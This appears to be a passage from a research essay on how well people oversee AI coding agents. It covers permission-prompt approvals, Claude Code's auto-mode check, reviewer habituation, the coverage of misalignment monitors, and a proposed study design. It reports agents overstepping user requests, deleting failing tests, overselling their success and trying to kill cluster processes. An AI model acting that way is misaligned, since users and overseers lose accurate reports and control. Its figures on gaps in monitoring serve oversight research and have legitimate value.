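Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

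| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the automated check, 943 would have been rejected. The catch rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw just one planted command, so these rates compare different people rather than the same people as they tire. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, the comparison would overstate how much refusals decline within a session.

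In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence about their attention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were bad. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they don't approve everything automatically. But a plan covers a whole task, and rejecting one is a natural way to ask for changes, so the two rates aren't comparable measures of attention.

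The study has clear limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. It is also unclear how much programming they knew, since Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while the caption to its chart calls them developers. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans on August 14.

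Its evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or caution.

An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. Auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company conceded that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch an agent overstepping in real work.

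### What a catch rate measures

To catch a dangerous command, a reviewer has to read it, recognise the danger and refuse. Everyone who caught it must therefore have looked, except for those who happened to refuse without reading. Let L be the share of people who look. Among them, d refuse a dangerous request and f refuse a harmless one. People who don't look can't tell the two apart, so they refuse both at the same rate, r. Then

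catch rate = L × d + (1 − L) × r

refusals of harmless requests = L × f + (1 − L) × r

Subtracting the second line from the first removes r:

catch rate − refusals of harmless requests = L × (d − f)

Since d − f cannot exceed 1, at least this share of people must have looked. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of them, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of all kinds, at least 10.6% of the testers looked at the planted command. For commands late in a session, the minimum falls to about 2%.

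The results don't rule out that all 1,053 testers read the command and that most of them either missed the danger or didn't care about it in a test environment.

Looking does set a ceiling on learning, since nobody can learn from a prompt they haven't read. But the catch rate doesn't tell us how high that ceiling is, and catching a command doesn't imply learning from it either. Two imaginary groups of 100 reviewers could have the same catch rate and completely different updating rates:

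| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Read the command | 14 | 80 |
| Refuse it | 14 | 14 |
| Think worse of the agent afterwards | 0 | 60 |

In Group A, the 14 people who refuse the command dismiss it as a fluke, and the updating rate for this prompt is 0%. In Group B, many people approve the command despite misgivings, as Ben did when he didn't want to overrule his colleague, and the updating rate is 60%. The catch rate alone therefore doesn't set a lower or upper bound on the updating rate.

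A refusal also leaves unclear whether the user has rejected a single action or the agent's whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between the two. Only rejecting the whole approach would be much evidence that the user had changed their view of the agent.

### Tests in which trouble was common

People catch far more bad requests when such requests are common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who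 doesn't know what is in the file.

With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the bad requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps. A fourth version presented the same facts as the log but stated explicitly that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Participants who saw it approved 24.2% of the bad requests. The last improvement could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference from the log version was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

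Much of the failure here came from a lack of understanding. Even someone who read the conventional prompt attentively could not have learned about the invoice rows from it. Scores on comprehension questions rose from 57.1% with that prompt to 81.7% with the fourth version. The median decision time also rose from 16 to 33 seconds, so better evidence may also have led people to look for longer.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the necessary actions through. But 88% of them approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% approved a public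 post announcing that the user was travelling. Many who approved the call probably understood it and didn't mind, so not every approval of overreach should be counted as a lapse in attention.

Another 35 participants first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but postponing the decision did not make them stricter. They approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked them about, while participants who had written no rules approved 40%.

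A browser game offers a larger but less controlled comparison. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 plays in which people approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. Players knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 64.7% approved the familiar-looking "npm run analyze", although the agent's history just above it showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Caution also led players to refuse many safe commands. For example, 45% blocked a routine command that clears out old build files.

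| Test | Bad requests | Refused bad ones | Refused harmless ones | Minimum who looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 11% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 37% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fourth version | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 62% |
| Yan, every action approved individually | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% | 54% |
| Browser game | 34% | about 66% | – | – |

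The people, commands and incentives differed between these tests, so we can't attribute the whole gap to how often people saw a bad request. Still, the game's players recognised most of the obviously destructive commands when on guard. If Anthropic's planted commands were as obvious as the company's description implies, most of the testers who approved them probably didn't read them.

### Checking without finding the fault

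Other people check carefully and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a visible defect that made a compulsory automated check fail, and in the other two, it had a silent defect that passed the check. For example, one program kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

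Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the other 43 attempts broke down:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example supplied | 23 |
| Tested for a different, plausible fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

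Only the first row clearly shows participants failing to look. In the next two, they looked, but in places that could not have revealed the defect. In the fourth, they had the answer on their screen and didn't understand it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants' confidence was a very poor guide to whether their code met the requirements. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that it met all of them at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while average confidence on those tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. The confidence ratings alone would not have revealed the improvement. Practice may explain part of it, and the ratings were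 about the finished code rather than the agent, so neither figure measures participants' view of the agent.

When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases, but when one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. This could mean that a failure makes people suspicious only until the next success, much as news fades in Sung's model of imperfect memory. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and across the whole experiment participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%).

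The study also gives a reason not to measure oversight by activity. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it, probably because they were reading or thinking.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and displays a trace of its steps with screenshots. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant noticed that the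 agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries of the trace. They identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

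For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new display. It cut the average time people took to identify a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. Overall accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 72.9% for the ordinary trace, too small a difference to mean much with 12 participants. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7, so a better summary could make reviewers more confident in a mistaken view. The researchers had told participants to check the answers, and participants spent about four minutes on each, so the main problem was misunderstanding rather than a failure to check.

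### What developers report

Outside the laboratory, people can skip review altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned off prompts or allowed everything. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, such as a request to run a setup script without showing what the script did. A few reports involved both problems. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they don't show how risky it is to turn off prompts.

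Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without their approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for connecting to the internet or outside tools (36%). The share who often approved some actions this way was similar among developers who reviewed code carefully (61%) and the others (67%). A count of someone's thorough code reviews would therefore be a poor guide to how closely they read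 permission prompts.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who knew of a problem may have revised their beliefs but not their habits, or people who give agents more freedom may run into more problems. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it took place at a single point in time. It also relied on people's own descriptions of how they work.

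Attackers can also exploit weak oversight. *Are You Sure?* (2026) ran an experiment with 303 participants and found that many were susceptible to deception by a compromised agent.

### Carelessness or economy

Anthropic interprets its 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. Dhanorkar and colleagues view similar behaviour more charitably, describing developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, rather than as laziness. The theory of rational inattention partly supports this view, because approving an action unread is the best policy when the expected harm is too small to justify reading it.

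The seeded test can't distinguish carelessness from sensible judgment, because its testers had almost nothing to lose and either kind of person might have clicked "approve". The fall from 17% to 5% could also reflect either fatigue or a reasonable response to the evidence. Someone who starts out expecting 1 bad request in 20, and gives that expectation the weight of 20 past requests, would expect only 1 in 70 after seeing 50 harmless ones, and could reasonably pay less attention. Giving reviewers a break could separate the two explanations, since it should restore attention lost to fatigue but not change how many bad requests reviewers expect.

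A better test is whether people review more carefully when more is at stake. Many say they do. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees read every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment said the tasks had felt unimportant and not worth more effort. Wu and colleagues accept that approving familiar or low-risk actions without close review can be reasonable.

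Their survey also contains the strongest evidence against the more charitable reading. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. This is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort, unless those developers had protections that the survey didn't cover.

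Saving effort probably explains much of reviewers' failure to look at routine prompts, but it doesn't explain why people who did check were so confident in faulty code. It can also lead to mistakes when no one is careless. In the inattention trap, a reviewer with an outdated view of the agent reads too little to find out that it has changed. Some of the harm may also fall on customers or colleagues, so the reviewer has less reason to look than those people would want.

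### When a second model does the approving

Auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. The check lets routine actions through and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on three of its plans.

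If the seeded test is even roughly right, the check will stop many dangerous commands that users would have approved. It may also leave users knowing less about their agents. During one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, and the check stopped it. If the agent then finds a safer route, the user may see only the successful result and think as highly of the agent as before. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one block. Some of those blocks will have been false alarms, but the others are evidence about the agent that users would once have seen in a prompt and may now have to find in the session log.

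## What review histories and session logs show

The field tests mostly covered a single session per person, so they can't show whether people review differently after months of working with agents. GitHub's public data can be used to check this because it records who reviewed each pull request, when, and with what result.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used AIDev, a collection of pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular GitHub projects. They followed the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these requests between January and July 2025. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each. A review could approve the code, ask for changes or only comment.

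Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later one. The contrast is sharper between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews. (The third row follows by subtraction.)

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
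| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half.

About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same. Someone with 17 reviews has only eight or nine in each half, so one decision moves the approval rate for that half by more than 11 points. The average rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but these histories are too short to show which reviewers changed.

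Approval rates for human-written code fell in the same projects while those for agents' code rose, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. The figure for people had fallen to 29.1% by June, and the figure for agents had risen to 41.7% by July. The typical size of an agent's pull request hardly changed, so smaller changes don't explain the rise. Yu and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each of 343 reviewers and found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, not with the date.

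The rise was clear only for GitHub's Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, three other coding agents, the 95% intervals all included zero. However, among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Yu and colleagues warn that very few people reviewed two agents often enough for a proper comparison.

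Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the agents' code got better. All four agents received updates during 2025, and better agents would have raised approvals of agents' code but not of people's, which is what the comparison with human-written code found. Only the regressions on date count against improvement in the agents as the explanation. They are weak evidence because each person's experience increases with the date, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two well.

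Reviewers who assign the agent's tasks may also have learned which ones it does well and how to describe them. The code would then improve with the reviewer's experience, even if the agent and the size of its changes stayed the same.

### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that agents deserve more trust, or a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval. They may also have become habituated, meaning that they inspected less after many good experiences. Yu and colleagues favour habituation because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely moved commented about as much as before. If trust had grown for good reasons, they argue, reviewers would have approved more but inspected just as thoroughly.

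Rational inattention instead predicts that reviewers will check less when fewer drafts are faulty. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who learns that the share of faulty drafts has fallen from 8% to 4.9% should cut their checking time by 22%, from 11.2 minutes to 8.8. That cut is as large as the drop in comments, and under the model it would be the right response to better code.

Comments are also a poor measure of reading. A reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, even if they read as closely as before. The wait is no better, since it is mostly time in the queue. If a reviewer cut their reading from ten minutes to five, a 13.5-hour wait would shrink by less than 1%. Yu and colleagues infer that active review got shorter, but they had no record of reading time.

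What would settle the matter is the number of faults that got through. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who correctly believes that a share p of drafts are faulty misses a fault with probability p†/p, where p† is the fault rate below which checking stops paying. The share of all drafts with a missed fault is therefore

p × (p†/p) = p†

or 0.85%, whether p is 8% or 4.9%. Reviewers whose growing trust is justified read less but let no more faults through per hundred drafts. If more faults get through, either the reviewers have come to trust the agent too much or their time has become scarcer, which a growing backlog would cause.

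Researchers could measure this by going back to old pull requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar test of oversight, in which assessors with enough time and resources work out the right answers for past cases and compare those answers with what overseers catch under a normal workload. Until somebody does this for the AIDev reviews, habituation and justified trust both remain plausible.

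*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up from September 2026, analysed the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, so its finding of the same rise in approvals is not independent confirmation. It also analysed the wording of 10,104 comments, measuring how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code and whether they asked for something. None of these measures declined steadily with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17.5 words.

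Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but their comments had as much substance as before. This suggests that they examined work closely less often, rather than skimming everything, much like people in the model who update rarely but fully. The evidence is only tentative, because reviews without comments have no wording to analyse.

The follow-up also tested whether wording could give early warning of changes in approval. In these data it could not, because approval changed before the frequency with which comments mentioned code. Each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than a random shuffle of the same comments would produce, but people's comments did not change in a common direction. The differences may come from the work under review, since comments written close together often concern the same project and shuffling breaks up that pattern.

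### More freedom and more interruptions

Users of Claude Code also give their agent more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

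Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with new users approving each action and experienced ones letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions follows from the change in settings, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer object by refusing an action and have to interrupt instead.

The comparison also mixes changes within people over time with differences between people. It covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred fewer prompts from the start.

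Many interruptions have little to do with a poor opinion of the agent. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which includes cases where the user had left something out. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). If the mix is the same for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

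Anthropic's data on its own staff include a measure of quality, which the GitHub study lacked. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures don't show whether people intervened often enough.

Another result suggests that users' trust may lag behind what agents can do. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth, whereas turn length should have jumped with each new release if it depended only on the models' abilities. Sticky information would produce a smooth rise because users would revise their opinion of the agent at different times, but so would product improvements or more ambitious tasks. If trust did lag, these users would be trusting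 the agent too little, the opposite of the error in the ten-reviewer example.

In February, the default settings required approval for each action, so a session without approval prompts usually meant that the user had chosen to work without them. After Anthropic changed the default in August, this was no longer true for many users.

### Objections after the agent has finished

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something had failed, so counting interruptions alone would miss about nine in ten objections.

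However, an objection is weak evidence that a user's view has changed. A language model rated how well each session had gone, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100, so users often objected in sessions that went reasonably well. The most common type of user kept a stable goal and corrected details along the way, and for them an objection such as "use the existing function instead" is routine.

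Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all of the committed code as when it wrote only part of it. Sessions where it wrote more than 99% grew from under 20% of all sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. In those sessions, users committed 65.0% of the code the agent produced, compared with 55.9% when they wrote the code together with the agent. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the higher share could reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

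A security scan helps somewhat in choosing between the two. It found 0.47 new potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines when the agent wrote practically all the code, 0.15 when the person and agent shared the work, and 0.12 when the person wrote all of it. So users kept more of the agent's code in the sessions where the code was less secure. This suggests less scrutiny, although people may have used agents for different kinds of projects, and a security scan misses most other faults.

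SWE-chat could also show how people respond to misleading reports from an agent. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, a research organisation, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 320 such sessions. The user's next message would often show whether they had noticed the exaggeration.

The developers volunteered, and the logs are attached to committed code, so abandoned sessions are probably underrepresented. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average success score would fall from 73 to 59.

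### A detailed record of the agent but not the reviewer

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) used logs that GitHub already displays publicly, so it didn't need volunteers. The dataset covers 635,886 sessions in 40,565 projects between May 2025 and September 2026, including failed sessions. Its 75.6 million log entries contain prompts, the agent's reasoning, each tool it used and what the tool returned. Almost all the sessions come from the Copilot agent.

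These data are very good for establishing what evidence was available. A researcher could find every session in which the agent deleted a failing test, along with the pull request that followed. In about 44% of sessions, somebody started the agent by commenting on a pull request, reviewing it or requesting fixes, so the data also contain many reactions to the agent's earlier work.

Linking a reaction to its cause is harder. AgentLogs does not include commits as separate records or connect pull request events, such as reviews and merges, to particular sessions or log entries. The comment that started a session is often missing from the session record, though it may appear in the log. The dataset doesn't identify the model for a quarter of sessions, which makes it harder to tell when the agent changed. It also doesn't record whether anybody opened the log.

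Researchers also cannot infer trust from how much people use the agent. Sessions peaked at about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September. Developers may have become disappointed with the agent, or they may have switched to agents on their own computers, which the dataset does not cover.

Editing a recorded session to make the agent behave worse doesn't show how the reviewer would have reacted. As Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) explain in *SWE-WhatIf*, each reply was a response to what the agent did at the time, so it may make no sense after a different action. They built a simulator that writes new replies based on what the user seemed to want. Its single replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, which is higher than earlier simulators scored but far too low for the replies to stand in for a reviewer's beliefs.

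Sixteen real users also read the simulator's replays of their own sessions with three different agents. Afterwards, 14 changed their ranking of the agents and 10 changed their first choice. This suggests that people readily revise their opinions when they see agents compared on their own work. But there was no control group, and some people change their answers even without new information, as some did in Eva and colleagues' household experiment.

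### How many alerts reach a person

AI companies use automated monitors to read their agents' logs, and people see only a tiny selection. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, triggered moderate-severity alerts. These alerts went to the company's safety and security teams, at an average of fewer than 50 a week. No conversations triggered the highest level of alert.

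Anthropic's figure is similar. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people review at most about one in a million of all transcripts. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, adds that an automated second stage first filters out false alarms, and that researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems review the rest.

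More of the work before a person responds is now automated. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers before the human response, including an AI agent that investigates suspicious cases.

The delay before evidence reaches a reviewer varies enormously. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor reviewed a session within 30 minutes of its end, and a person still had to read any alert after that. *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers who build on OpenAI's models that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a problem with it. At the other extreme, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic discovered a January incident only in August. Even attentive reviewers could not have used that incident to update their views during those seven months. Anthropic's search flagged 9.2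 million transcripts, about 2% of those it scanned.

Alerts also give a distorted picture of an agent. People who read only the fifty most suspicious cases a week learn about its worst behaviour, but very little about how often it fails at ordinary work. If they read only as many cases as they have time for, they would still read fifty after the agent became four times worse. The number of transcripts the monitors flag would better reflect such a change, as long as the monitors stayed the same.

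### What each log field can show

Companies can use some of the same records to measure their reviewers' workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists approvals per hour, dwell time (how long a reviewer keeps an item open), and how often reviewers escalate a decision or overrule the agent. These are reasonable measures of workload, but none directly measures what a reviewer believes.

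The order of events can reveal more than any single event. If a reviewer opens the log, finds that the agent deleted a test, and a few minutes later changes their settings to require approval for every edit to a test file, what they read probably changed their mind. The settings change alone might reflect a new company rule, and opening the log alone might mean nothing.

| Log field | Did the person look? | Did their view change? | Did they act? |
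|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a diff or log | They had it on screen, but may not have read it | Cannot tell | No |
| Dwell time | Probably, if it was long and they weren't doing something else | Weak evidence, since a difficult task also takes longer | No |
| Comment | Yes, if it discusses specific code | Shows their opinion of this work, but not necessarily of the agent | Yes, if it asks for a change |
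| Approval | Cannot tell | Cannot tell, since their view may have shifted without crossing the threshold for rejection | Yes, by letting the work through |
| Interruption | Usually, though they may only have noticed that the agent was slow | Weak evidence, since many interruptions just add information | Yes, by stopping the current work |
| Settings change | Cannot tell | Fairly good evidence, if they chose it themselves and not just for convenience | Yes, and it affects later actions too |

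## A study that would estimate the updating rate

The proposed study would measure what reviewers believe as well as what they do. It would combine weekly questions, an independent audit of the agent, changes with known dates, and a record of what each reviewer opened.

### Asking for a number and checking it

Each week, the researchers ask 40 reviewers of the same coding agent for the probability that its next piece of work will have a serious defect. They define a serious defect beforehand, for instance as one that must be fixed before the code goes to customers. Each reviewer answers for thirteen weeks, which gives twelve weekly changes per person.

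The study should pay reviewers for accurate answers, but a standard reward gives them little incentive to be accurate when failures are rare. Henckel and colleagues paid their students £18 minus £18 times the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counted as 0 or 1. Under that rule, a reviewer who answers 2% when the true rate is 8% can expect to lose £18 × 0.06², or about 6 pence, compared with answering 8%. *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024) used a steeper rule for people forecasting inflation, offering $10 for an exact forecast and halving that amount for each percentage point of error. If the researchers applied that rule to the agent's audited failure rate, a reviewer who was six points off would get about 16 cents.

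Reviewers should be paid after the study ends, because they could infer from weekly payments how wrong they had been. Henckel and colleagues paid for one randomly chosen round, and paying for one randomly chosen week would likewise give reviewers no reason to prepare for a particular date.

Meanwhile, auditors who don't know the reviewers' answers check a random sample of the agent's work. If they check 50 tasks a week and the true failure rate is 8%, one week's estimate has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, which is too large for the estimate to be much use. Pooling the six weeks before a change, and separately the six weeks after it, would give estimates of about 2% and 8%, with standard errors of 0.8 and 1.6 points. The reward should therefore depend on a pooled figure too.

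### Changes with known dates

Ana, who read the logs, and Dev, who didn't, had almost the same estimate because their agent hadn't changed. To measure how long each reviewer takes to respond to a change, the researchers need the agent to change on a date they know.

A model release has a known date, but it usually reaches all reviewers at once, and the announcement may itself prompt them to pay closer attention. A company could solve the first problem by switching a randomly chosen half of the reviewers to the new model several weeks before the rest. Reviewers still on the old model would show how much answers change without a new model.

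The researchers can also create the change themselves by planting harmless defects in about six of every hundred tasks a reviewer receives, starting in a randomly chosen week. An automatic filter removes the defects before the work goes any further. Each planted defect should leave a clear trace in the log, so that anyone who opens the log can learn from it. Planted defects must also count towards the failure rate that determines the reward, because otherwise reviewers who correctly raised their estimates would lose money.

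Random timing also helps separate reviewers' responses to a change in the agent from shifts that occur as they repeat a task. In Biswas and colleagues' data, about 37% of answers changed on each of the first three trials of a task, compared with 29% to 33% on later ones. If every reviewer's agent changed in the third week, the researchers could mistake a similar decline for a slow response to that change.

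### Handing people the news

A reviewer who doesn't respond to a change may have missed the evidence, or seen it and not changed their mind. Economists separate these possibilities with information-provision experiments, in which they randomly choose who receives a piece of news and compare how beliefs change. In *Inflation Expectations and Information Rigidity*, Akarsu, Aktug and colleagues gave Turkish firms inflation forecasts and the official target, all already public. These firms' expectations fell relative to those of firms that received nothing, so at least some had not been making full use of the public information.

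The proposed study could do the same by sending a random half of the reviewers the auditors' findings. The usual regression is

change in belief = a + b × (informed × gap) + c × informed + d × gap

"Informed" is 1 for reviewers who receive the findings and 0 for the others, and the gap is the audited rate minus the reviewer's earlier belief. d measures movement towards the audited rate that would have happened without the findings, perhaps because reviewers think harder the second time or correct a typing error. b is the extra share of the gap that the findings close.

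Suppose the audited rate is 8% and reviewers initially believe it is 2%. Those who receive the findings raise their estimates by an average of 4.8 points, and those who don't raise theirs by 1.8 points. The first group has closed 80% of the 6-point gap and the second 30%, so b is 0.5. If people who find the evidence themselves respond as strongly as people who receive it, about 38% of the second group (1.8/4.8) must have found it. That assumption is debatable, because people who go looking may already suspect something and respond more strongly.

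The uninformed half should also get a message, about something unrelated to the agent's reliability. In Eva and colleagues' American experiment, people made more revisions after even an irrelevant fact than after no message. The findings should include the failures themselves, since Kovach and colleagues found that an accuracy figure alone barely changed how people updated. The effects Akarsu and colleagues found diminished over time, so the researchers should keep asking the reviewers for several weeks after the message.

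### Whether beliefs move, then how far

The researchers then use the double-hurdle method to estimate the chance that a reviewer's answer changes in a given week and, separately, the size of the change. Because they know what each reviewer opened, they can split that chance into the chance of opening the log and the chance of changing an answer after opening it. An updating rate of 0.3 could mean that half the reviewers open the log in a given week and 60% of those change their answer, or that 30% open it and all of those change their answer.

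Henckel and colleagues found that people who updated less often tended to make a larger share of the Bayesian update when they did. The researchers should therefore allow for a correlation, across reviewers, between how often they update and how far they move. They should also compare the size of each move both with what the reviewer could have known and with the audited rate.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression of average errors on average revisions would provide a check that doesn't depend on deciding which individual answers count as updates. The regression needs successive forecasts of the same outcome, so each week reviewers would also have to give a figure for the week after next.

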